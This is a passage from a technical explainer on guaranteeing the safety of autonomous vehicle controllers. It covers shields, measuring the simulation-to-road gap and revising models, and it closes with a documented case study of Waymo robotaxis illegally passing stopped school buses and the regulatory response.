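SRI International objected that guards add computation and delay, require larger safety margins and, for complex controllers, may have no useful bounds to rely on. The amount of computation while driving depends on the design. Looking up a table or evaluating Prebet and colleagues' inequality takes very little, but Yan and colleagues' system runs up to 11 neural networks at every step. Computing a shield in advance is still difficult because of the explosion in the number of states.

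The objection about delay is stronger. The patent also mentions hysteresis, in which the car's response lags behind a change in the danger, so it might keep braking after the road has cleared. Yan and colleagues report that switching between a learned controller and a different kind of controller commonly causes instability and sudden jolts. They use several networks of the same type partly to avoid this.

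Planning for the worst case requires larger margins. In the earlier example with both cars at 20 m/s, allowing for weaker brakes added ten metres to the gap, which the car has to keep even when its brakes are working perfectly. The two experiments show no loss of progress from such margins, but there would probably be some in dense traffic. A guard enforcing the rule about leaving room for the vehicle behind would have blocked about a quarter of the human lane changes that Esterle and colleagues examined.

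A stricter threshold has a similar effect. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a small grid world with pools of lava, where the threshold determines how far the shield keeps the agent from the lava.

The last objection, about complex controllers, mostly doesn't apply to shields. A shield tests the proposed action without needing to describe how the controller chose it, so the same shield works for a small program or a huge neural network. But the vehicle and the traffic around it do have to be simple enough to model.

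The usual reply to SRI's case is that a check before release can't cover situations missing from the model, but a shield computed from the same model has the same gaps. If the model has no motorcycles, neither method will prevent a collision with one. However, a guard doesn't depend on an estimate of how often a situation occurs or how often the controller chooses badly in it. Even if emergency stops are too rare to affect a 0.99 bound, a guard with the right braking rule would intervene when one is needed.

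| Fault | Check before release | Shield on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A bad choice in a rare situation that the model includes | Can pass if it is rare enough | Blocks the choice |
| A car that never sets off across an empty junction | Fails a rule that requires it to cross | Permits every step if the rules only forbid collisions |
| Many small risks over a long trip | Counts them together | May permit each one |
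| A vehicle type missing from the model | Misses it | Misses it |
| A wrong distance from the sensors | Finds the effect only if the model includes such errors | Tests the action against the wrong distance |

Engineers can also check the controller and the shield together before release. Replacing each blocked action with its substitute gives a new policy, and a model checker can calculate how often that policy breaks a rule or fails to make progress. If the shield intervenes in a large share of encounters, the controller probably needs repair, since the car would depend heavily on the shield's sensors and timing.

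## Measuring how far the model departs from the road

A release check and a shield both depend on a model of the car and its surroundings. Behaviour in a model or simulator differs from behaviour on the road, and researchers call this difference the reality gap. Engineers can measure parts of this gap and allow for them in a guarantee.

### Where the two differ

| Source of the gap | Driving example | Assumption of the proof that it breaks |
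|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | On a wet road, the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 8, so it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 25. | The car can always brake at a stated rate. |
| Sensing | The car places itself half a metre too far left, so it drives over a line that it seems to be inside. | The controller receives true positions and speeds. |
| Timing | A busy computer takes 0.6 seconds over a decision instead of 0.1. | The controller decides at least once every $T$ seconds. |
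| Other people | Drivers in the next lane speed up when they see the car's indicator. | The estimated transition probabilities still apply. |
| Situations never modelled | A ladder falls off the truck ahead. | The model's states cover everything that can happen. |

Many simulators assume that every computation takes a fixed time, which makes timing easy to overlook. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that the slowest decisions often matter more than the average. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and one in 1,000 takes 0.6 seconds. The average hardly changes, but a slow decision occurs about every 100 seconds, and at 20 m/s the car travels 12 metres before that decision is ready. Racing cars drive close to the limits of their tyres, so ordinary cars can usually tolerate more delay.

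Errors that are harmless separately can cause a crash together, so tests that vary one error at a time can miss it. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s detects a stationary truck 34 metres ahead. If it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 29 metres. Brakes that deliver only 7 m/s² add 3.6 metres, and a reaction time of 0.4 seconds adds 4. With either problem alone, the car still stops in time, but with both it needs 36.6 metres and hits the truck.

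### Recorded drives, simulators and test tracks

Engineers can measure the gap by giving the model a state and action from a recorded drive and comparing its prediction with what happened next. If the model predicts that the truck will be 18.0 metres ahead after one second and the recording shows 17.4, the error is 0.6 metres. They can also compare a detector's output on real images with its output on simulated images of the same scene.

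Recordings can't replace closed-loop tests because nothing in them responds to the controller. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts recordings as evidence about sensors and perception but not about driving.

Engineers can run the same scenario in a simulator and on a test track to gather evidence about driving. They can also combine the two by having a real car on an empty track react to simulated traffic. This tests the real brakes and computer without putting anyone in the car's way, but the other drivers are still simulated.

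If both runs produce traces, engineers can evaluate the same STL formula on each and compare the robustness. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for a car meeting a pedestrian. They specified the scenarios and the safety rule formally, generated test cases in simulation, and selected some for the track. The rule was

$$G(\mathit{dist} > 2.5),$$

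which requires the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. They made 23 track runs:

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

Track tests confirmed the simulator's prediction for 62.5% of the runs it had predicted to be unsafe and 93.3% of those it had predicted to be safe. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' terms, the three runs in the top right are false alarms, which waste engineers' time, and the one in the bottom left is false confidence, which can let a dangerous car pass testing.

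With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and from 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones. Even these are too narrow, because the 23 runs repeated only seven test cases. The researchers also chose the cases, so the shares don't measure how often the simulator would be right in ordinary traffic. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to extend a guarantee to the real car. The study is six years old and covers only one simulator and one driving system.

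Robustness is more informative than the verdicts. Suppose a car comes within 3.1 metres of the pedestrian in simulation and 2.3 metres on the track. Its robustness falls from 0.6 to −0.2 metres, and the verdict changes from pass to fail. If the distances were 9 and 6 metres, the difference between simulation and track would be almost four times as large, but the car would pass both times. Engineers therefore need the most accurate simulation for cases close to the limit.

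The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies published since 2018, 132 of which include a matched or direct comparison between simulation and reality. In the newer work it describes, failures found in simulation transfer only partly to physical vehicles, and different simulators give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Some researchers combine several simulators, but simulators can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that a real car would behave the same way.

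The review has no newer overall figures to compare with the 62.5% and 93.3%. Only 34 of the studies measured a safety outcome such as collisions, whereas 107 compared sensor data or perception. More realistic images are useful only if they change what the car does, and the review could not establish how many studies had shown that a difference in the images led to a different test verdict. The review calls for shared collections of paired runs that report all four cells of a table like the one above.

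The gap can also affect the choice between controllers. Maghsoumi and Fallah describe a "performance flip", in which the controller that ranks highest in simulation does worse than the others on real hardware. This can happen when training rewards a controller for exploiting features found only in the simulator, such as unrealistically smooth motion. Engineers who repair a controller in simulation should therefore test both the old and new versions on the track.

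### Subtracting the gap from the margin

Suppose a simulated car never comes closer than 4.0 metres to a pedestrian. The rule requires more than 2.5 metres, so the margin is 1.5 metres. If engineers know that the distance on the road is always within 0.9 metres of the simulated distance, the margin on the road is at least

$$1.5 - 0.9 = 0.6 \text{ metres},$$

and the real car also satisfies the rule. Another way to get this guarantee is to require $G(\mathit{dist} > 3.4)$ in the simulator.

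The same subtraction works for more complicated STL formulas about this distance, because taking a minimum, a maximum or a negation never enlarges the error. But the bound has to hold at every moment of the run. If a car travelling at 10 m/s starts half a second late on the track, its position differs from the simulated one by five metres, even if its closest approach to the pedestrian is the same. Engineers have to synchronize the two runs or accept a much larger bound.

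Subtracting the 0.9-metre bound on the gap from a simulated margin of 0.7 metres leaves −0.2 metres. The car might still obey the rule on the road, but the simulation can't guarantee it. A violation is certain only if the simulated margin is below −0.9 metres. For margins between −0.9 and 0.9 metres, engineers need a track test or a tighter bound.

A probability can carry over to the real car in a similar way. Suppose the simulated car keeps a margin of more than 0.9 metres with probability 0.998, and the gap bound fails in at most 0.5% of encounters. The real car then obeys the rule with probability at least $0.998 - 0.005 = 0.993$, which meets a bound of 0.99. If the gap bound could fail in 1% of encounters, the guarantee would drop to 0.988.

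### Simulation-gap functions

A single bound has to cover the worst situation, so it is larger than necessary in all the others. A simulation-gap function gives a separate bound for each state $x$ and action $u$:

$$|\hat f_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)| \leq \gamma_i(x,u).$$

Here $f$ is the next state according to a simple set of equations, $\hat f$ is the next state in a more detailed simulator, and $i$ selects one variable, such as position.

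Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, find such a bound and use it as follows.

1. They start the equations and the simulator in the same states, apply the same actions, and record the differences after one step.
2. They train a small neural network to give a value at least as large as every recorded difference, but no larger than necessary.
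3. They add a constant to cover the states and actions between the samples. This requires a limit on how quickly the difference can change from one state to the next.
4. They design a controller that satisfies the rule for any error within the bound at each step.

The controller has to correct errors as it drives because they accumulate. If each 0.1-second step can add 0.05 metres of position error and nothing corrects it, the error can reach 0.9 metres after 18 steps, or 1.8 seconds.

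The constant in the third step can be larger than the measured gap. In a test with a small simulated robot, the network's bound for one position coordinate was at most 0.11, while the published settings imply a constant of about 0.20. Their sum, 0.31, is slightly more than the robot could travel along that axis in one step.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the approach to simulators that include random noise. A controller designed with an earlier gap function, which did not account for the noise, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting position.

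The formal guarantee bounds the average next state, so it applies only to the average path, not to individual runs. A car that drifts a metre to the left in half its runs and a metre to the right in the other half has an average path down the middle of the lane. The paper's figure of 95.95% is the confidence that the gap bounds are correct, not the share of runs that are safe.

Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The robot can move at most 0.01 in one step, but the bound allows an error of about 0.112, or roughly 11 steps of movement. Covering the robot's possible states as densely as the paper describes takes at least 4.9 million starting points. With 441 actions and 1,000 repetitions for each point, that requires more than two trillion simulated steps, or about 69 million a second over the reported 8.7 hours. This speed is implausible for the single computer described,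 so the collision counts are better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

Both papers compare equations with a simulator, not with a real vehicle. The full gap has two parts:

$$|\text{road} - \text{equations}| \leq |\text{road} - \text{simulator}| + |\text{simulator} - \text{equations}|.$$

The papers bound the second part and assume that the first is small. If the 0.9 metres in the pedestrian example came from such a comparison, and the simulator could itself be wrong by 0.8 metres, the total could reach 1.7 metres, more than the simulated margin of 1.5. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real systems to future work. They also cite a 2023 method by Akella and colleagues that models the real world directly. That method gives a single number for the gap and assumes that the same start and actions always lead to the same result, which is a poor assumption for traffic.

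### When the mix of situations changes

Engineers can also bound the gap statistically. Suppose they make 99 paired runs, and the largest gap between simulator and track is 0.9 metres. There is at least a 99% chance that the gap in the next run will be no larger, since each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the largest gap. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which derives guarantees from past errors.

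The calculation requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information and the next run comes from the same mix of situations as the others. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies across test cases, not to each scenario separately. If 1% of runs are on ice, the bound could hold in 99% of runs and still fail every time the road is icy.

A guarantee can survive a limited change in the mix. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the test mix and the road mix, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then, for a controller that behaves the same way in each situation,

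$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{road}}[\text{rule holds}] \geq \Pr\nolimits_{\text{test}}[\text{rule holds}] - \delta.$$

The earlier controller crashes whenever the car in front makes an emergency stop, so it succeeds with probability 0.999 if one test scenario in 1,000 includes such a stop. For the table, we assume that only the frequency of emergency stops changes.

| Emergency stops per 1,000 encounters on the road | $\delta$ | Guaranteed probability | Meets the 0.99 bound? |
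|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.995 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.980 | No |

This controller would fail at the rates in the table. Another controller with the same test result might do better, because the inequality assumes that the controller fails in every added situation. When the change is too large, the tests no longer support the claim, and engineers need new tests.

Sometimes engineers know that no situation is more than, say, three times as common on the road as in the tests. A failure rate of 0.2% in the tests can then rise to at most 0.6% on the road. This limit does not apply if the road includes situations that never occur in the tests, because those situations are more than three times as common on the road.

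Finding $\delta$ is the hard part. Engineers can count emergency stops, but $\delta$ covers every kind of event, including those nobody thought to count. Even for one kind of event, engineers need 598 independent road encounters without that event to show with 95% confidence that it occurs in less than 0.5% of encounters. Software that detects changes in the data helps only partly. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a large change may not affect any verdict, while a dangerous one may barely alter an overall measure. For example, a new taxi colour could change many images without affecting safety, while a few more cyclists without lights could affect it greatly.

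### Revising a model and keeping its proof

Data from the road can show that a model is wrong, and some faults appear only after release, as when Waymo's vehicles broke the school-bus rule. Changing the model normally invalidates any proof based on it. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by starting with several candidate models, each with its own control rule and proof. The vehicle takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, a monitor compares the observed motion with every candidate and removes those that could not have produced it.

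Suppose the candidate models put a car's full braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, 6 on a wet road and 4 on snow. Stopping from 20 m/s would take 25, 33 or 50 metres, so the car at first allows 50. If it then brakes fully on an empty stretch and slows at 6 m/s², the monitor removes the other two models and the car can allow 33 metres. One version of the algorithm favours actions that help to rule out models in this way.

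The method works only if one of the original candidates is accurate. On ice, the car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 100 metres to stop. A brake test would then contradict all three candidates and leave the car with no proved rule for choosing its next action. Without that test, the controller might not detect the problem until the car needed to stop. If the road changes from wet to icy, the method also needs a candidate that includes the change.

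Engineers can widen the set of candidates with what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together. For example, if engineers add a braking delay to the model, the car must keep a longer distance and the proof must cover it. Fulton and Platzer recommend doing most of this before the vehicle drives, because producing new proofs takes a lot of computing.

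With a small Markov chain, engineers can re-estimate the probabilities and repeat the check. But if they have changed the controller, the old recordings may no longer describe the traffic. Suppose an update makes the lane-change car indicate earlier, and some drivers in the left lane respond by closing the gap. The car completes only 70 of its next 100 attempts to move left, although the chain predicts 89. If the chain were right, the chance of 70 or fewer would be less than one in 500,000, so engineers should reject the old estimate.

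Suppose that in the other 30 attempts the car slows down 10 times and keeps its speed 20 times. The probability of reacting to the truck within two further steps of starting to move left is now $0.70 + 0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.98$. From the start, the probability of reacting within three steps becomes

$$0.49 \cdot 0.98 + 0.49 \cdot 0.998 + 0.02 \cdot 0.99 = 0.989.$$

It was 0.998 before the update. The car now fails the 0.99 bound because other people changed how they drive, but a check that used the old recordings would still pass it.

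A simulator that has learned from recordings has the same weakness. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a good match with recorded drives doesn't show how well the simulator works once the car departs from them. Some earlier evidence remains valid after an update. For instance, new steering software doesn't change the car's stopping distance if the brakes are the same, but it may change how other drivers respond. The review lists as an open question how much engineers can safely reduce repeat testing.

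### What has no bound yet

None of these methods can bound how drivers will react to a controller they have never encountered. The KeYmaera X proof avoids this problem for two cars on one straight lane by allowing the car in front to do anything its engine and brakes permit. In dense traffic, making the same assumption about every nearby driver would rule out most lane changes, so engineers have to assume some cooperation, and the proof then holds only if drivers cooperate as assumed.

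There is also no such bound for driving from camera images. The gap functions cover systems with two or three variables, and the number of samples they need multiplies with each added variable, as the number of states in a model does. The car's estimate of its own position has received little attention. The review classified none of the 235 studies as mainly about this part of the gap, although seven included it among their research targets.

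Engineers can't measure the model's error in situations missing from both the model and the tests, because they have no paired runs to compare. They can count encounters to estimate an upper limit on how common these situations are, but the count doesn't show what the car will do in them. If they see none in 10,000 independent encounters, they can claim with 95% confidence that such situations make up less than about 0.03% of encounters. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day could still meet an average of up to about three such situations daily, and its cars might crash in all of them.

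## How Waymo's vehicles broke the school-bus rule after release

U.S. traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and to stay stopped until its signals turn off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo changed its software that November, but the violations continued. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began to investigate whether the change had worked.

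### The rule as a formula

Let *signalsActive* mean that the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and let *passing* mean that the car is moving past the bus. The rule is then

$$G\big((\mathit{busStopped} \land \mathit{signalsActive}) \to (\neg\mathit{passing}\ W\ \neg\mathit{signalsActive})\big),$$

where $W$ is the weak "until", which a car still satisfies if the recording ends while it is waiting.

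An engineer in a hurry might write that the car must eventually stop:

$$G\big((\mathit{busStopped} \land \mathit{signalsActive}) \to F\,\mathit{stopped}\big).$$

The two formulas disagree about exactly the behaviour that caused the trouble.

| What the car does | Eventually stop | Don't pass until the signals end |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and waits for the signals to end | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Stops, then passes while the stop arm is out | Satisfied | Violated |
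| Passes without stopping, then stops at a red light further on | Satisfied | Violated |
| Stops and never moves again | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The last row shows that the correct formula still needs a second rule about setting off again. But the formula is a safety property, so a guard on the vehicle can enforce it without a deadline.

The predicates need as much care as the operators. *Passing* has to cover a car that approaches the bus from behind, from the front or from a side street, because Waymo's cars passed buses from at least the last two directions. When the rule begins to apply is also open to argument. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter with questions for Waymo, the regulator NHTSA includes cases where a car passes a bus that is only preparing to load, for example one whose stop arm has begun to move. Under that definition, the rule's premise has to become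 true before the arm is fully out.

A car may also be too close to stop when the signals come on. At 35 mph, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 31 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres away, it will break the formula whatever it does, so the rule needs an exception like the one for drivers cut off by another car.

### Atlanta and Austin

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm on the other side. Nobody was in the car to supervise it. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week,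 and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

School districts recorded more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's schools reported six since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19. One car there drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

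The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall but declined to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

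### Two rules in conflict

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, gives the best account of the cause. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it might be in the way of that bus, or of another priority vehicle, and set off again to clear the road. This programming predated the fault, which according to Waymo appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. It changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a waiting car as blocking the bus.

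The car had therefore detected the bus and begun to follow the rule, but it then gave priority to a second rule. A car can follow both by waiting for the signals to end and then getting out of the way, unless it must clear the road before the bus finishes loading. Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from putting the second rule first, which amounts to ranking the rules, as Halder and colleagues' planner does.

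A proof about the planner alone could have missed this fault. Suppose engineers had proved in July that the planner never passes a loading bus, on the assumption that the prediction software never reports a waiting car as blocking that bus. That assumption could have become false in August without any change to the planner. To catch this, the engineers would have had to repeat the check on the whole system, or at least test the assumption again.

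A test could also have missed it by being too short. Suppose that in each second of waiting there is a 0.1% chance that the car wrongly decides to move, independently of the other seconds. The probability that it waits correctly is

$$0.999^{10} \approx 0.990 \quad\text{for a ten-second stop,}\qquad 0.999^{60} \approx 0.942 \quad\text{for a one-minute stop.}$$

The same car barely meets a bound of 0.99 in the first case and clearly fails it in the second. These numbers are invented, and real errors probably come in clusters, but a model of this rule has to include how long buses actually stop.

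Waymo's account may not explain every case. The company dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo doesn't name the city, so this may not be the Atlanta incident. Atlanta's count of six cases goes back to May, and any that happened before the August release had some other cause.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

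Waymo identified the fault in October and installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin district complained that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo reported making updates, according to Republic World (2025). Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars involved may not have received it yet.

On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, an Austin official told Fox Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The car had plenty of time to react, whereas one that arrives just as the signals come on might not. Nobody has published the cause. By late January the district's count had reached 23, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

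The best-documented later incident happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped on an undivided road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Four other vehicles then drove past the bus while the Waymo waited.

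After stopping, the car queried a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, on whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and there was no crash.

The assistant's answer set *signalsActive* to false in the formula, although the bus's signals were active. Once the car accepted that value, the formula's premise was false, so the formula no longer prohibited passing. A monitor that used the assistant's answer would have recorded no violation, while one that used the true state of the lights would have recorded a violation as soon as the car drew level with the bus.

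A model of the whole system therefore has to include the assistant, much as Badithela and colleagues include a detector's errors. If a car asks about every bus and one answer in 200 is a wrong "No", its probability of obeying the rule can't exceed 0.995 unless something else prevents it from acting on that answer. For example, the car could stay stopped whenever its own cameras still show flashing red lights. The NTSB hasn't published what the car's sensors detected, what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong.

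The NTSB also hasn't determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigation's findings. The record shows both the assistant's error and a system that let a single "No" release the car, and investigators may conclude that both contributed.

| Event | Cause given in public records | Link that failed | Would a guard with the correct formula have kept the car stopped? |
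|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, cases covered by the recall | The car moved so as not to block a priority vehicle | The order of two rules | Yes, if the car still recognised the signals |
| 1 December 2025 | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant wrongly answered "No" | The value of *signalsActive* | Only if it didn't rely on that answer |
| Other incidents after the fix | Under investigation | Unknown | Unknown |

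The third column has no entry for the formula because no public record found shows whether Waymo had written this rule in temporal logic or checked it with a model checker before release. The case is therefore not evidence that formal verification failed, or that it would have prevented the violations.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for all tests, simulations, analyses and evaluations relating to the incidents. The request didn't name temporal-logic checks, but it was broad enough to include them. The agency also asked when a car or a remote assistant may decide to proceed past a stopped bus. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply. Its answers might show whether it ran a temporal-logic check, but they don't appear to be public.

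### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to review whether the recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed its update. The query will also look for the causes of these later incidents, but opening it doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

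"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total, which isn't public, and because the periods being compared differ so much in length. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and almost a year between the update and the query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 in those nine weeks and 60 in the roughly 35 school weeks that followed. The rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7, even though most of the incidents came after the fix. If the fleet also met more buses per week in the second period, the rate per encounter would have fallen by an even larger proportion.

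Cars with the new software kept breaking the rule, so the update had not solved the problem, although the majority doesn't show that it made no difference. The January event suggests one reason, since changing how the software ranks two rules doesn't fix a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation. In the recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while the two school districts had documented 25 cases by then. The event that Waymo lists as the first known case led to no citation.

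Calculating how reliable the cars are requires knowing how many stopped buses they met, a number NHTSA asked Waymo to provide for every vehicle. If the 25 cases were the only violations in 2,500 encounters, the cars obeyed the rule 99% of the time; if there were 25,000 encounters, the rate was 99.9%. At the higher rate, the fleet would easily pass a check with a bound of 0.99, like the one for the slow-truck rule, and would still have produced every incident in the school districts' files. The traffic law sets no acceptable rate, so whoever writes the probabilistic formula has to choose one and defend it.

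### Collisions and human drivers

Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions and that its sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while cars passed buses, so a car that breaks the school-bus rule may still brake for a child. But 25 passes without a collision are too few to show that passing is safe. If the passes were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision probability would be about 11% per pass, though the actual risk is probably much lower.

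(In a separate case, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Education Week reports minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened a different investigation.)

Waymo's general safety record is stronger evidence in its favour. The company claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers have in the same cities, and NPR notes that independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. But these figures cover crashes of all kinds and don't measure obedience to a particular traffic rule, so a fleet can do well on them and still break that rule.

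KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the company maintained its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, and School Bus Fleet reports thousands of stop-arm violations in Austin, the vast majority by human drivers.

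But there are also far more human drivers. If bus cameras had recorded 5,000 violations by people over the same period as Waymo's 23, Waymo's share would be just under 0.5%. Its cars would have done better than human drivers only if they made up more than that share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and no public figure shows whether they did. The districts' records can't show it because bus cameras capture only the vehicles that pass, not those that wait. Waymo's safety board looked at rates of human violations before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

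A software fault also spreads further than one driver's habit of ignoring stop arms, because a release reaches thousands of cars within weeks. A good repair reaches them just as quickly, which is one reason to hold a fleet to a stricter bound than an individual driver.

### Who has to check a vehicle before release

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it doesn't approve new technologies in advance. The agency investigates possible defects and violations afterwards.

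In the school-bus case, Waymo decided for itself that its August release was ready, and later that the fix was. In its recall report, Waymo mentioned "successful validation" of the fix but didn't describe the tests. It also left blank the fields for any federal safety standard the cars had failed to meet. The rule they broke in Austin is in the Texas Transportation Code, so certifying that a car meets federal standards wouldn't by itself show that it obeys that rule.

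After release, the regulator has more power. It can demand documents, and its letter to Waymo warned of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. A recall has less practical effect on a robotaxi fleet than on privately owned cars. Waymo owns all the vehicles, so it had no other owners to notify, and it had updated every vehicle more than three weeks before it filed the report. The recall did add a public description of the fault and a stated remedy, against which NHTSA can now compare the later incidents. Waymo has welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

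States can also require their own permits. In California, Waymo deals with both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. After the DMV approved a larger operating area and a new type of vehicle, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter Summary Form*, 2026).

A state can also restrict a permit it has issued. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (Sega, 2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article, reports that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways in November 2026. Three of the cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. The DMV cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including one in May. Waymo (2026) had already recalled 3,871 vehicles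 in June to correct their behaviour in such zones. As with the school buses, the violations recurred after a fix, but this time an authority barred the cars from the roads in question within days.

The main alternative to self-certification is type approval, which the European Union and Britain use and on which United Nations vehicle regulations are based. A government authority must approve a type of vehicle, usually based on tests and documents, before the manufacturer may sell it. The American federal system does not require this outside approval.

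An outside examiner might not have caught the school-bus fault. The tests would have needed a bus that stayed stopped long enough for the car's software to reverse its initial decision, and a remote assistant who sometimes gave wrong answers. The examiner would also have had to retest after each relevant software update. By Waymo's account, the version in use before August 2025 didn't show the fault, so an approval based on that version would have been correct when granted but out of date by mid-September.
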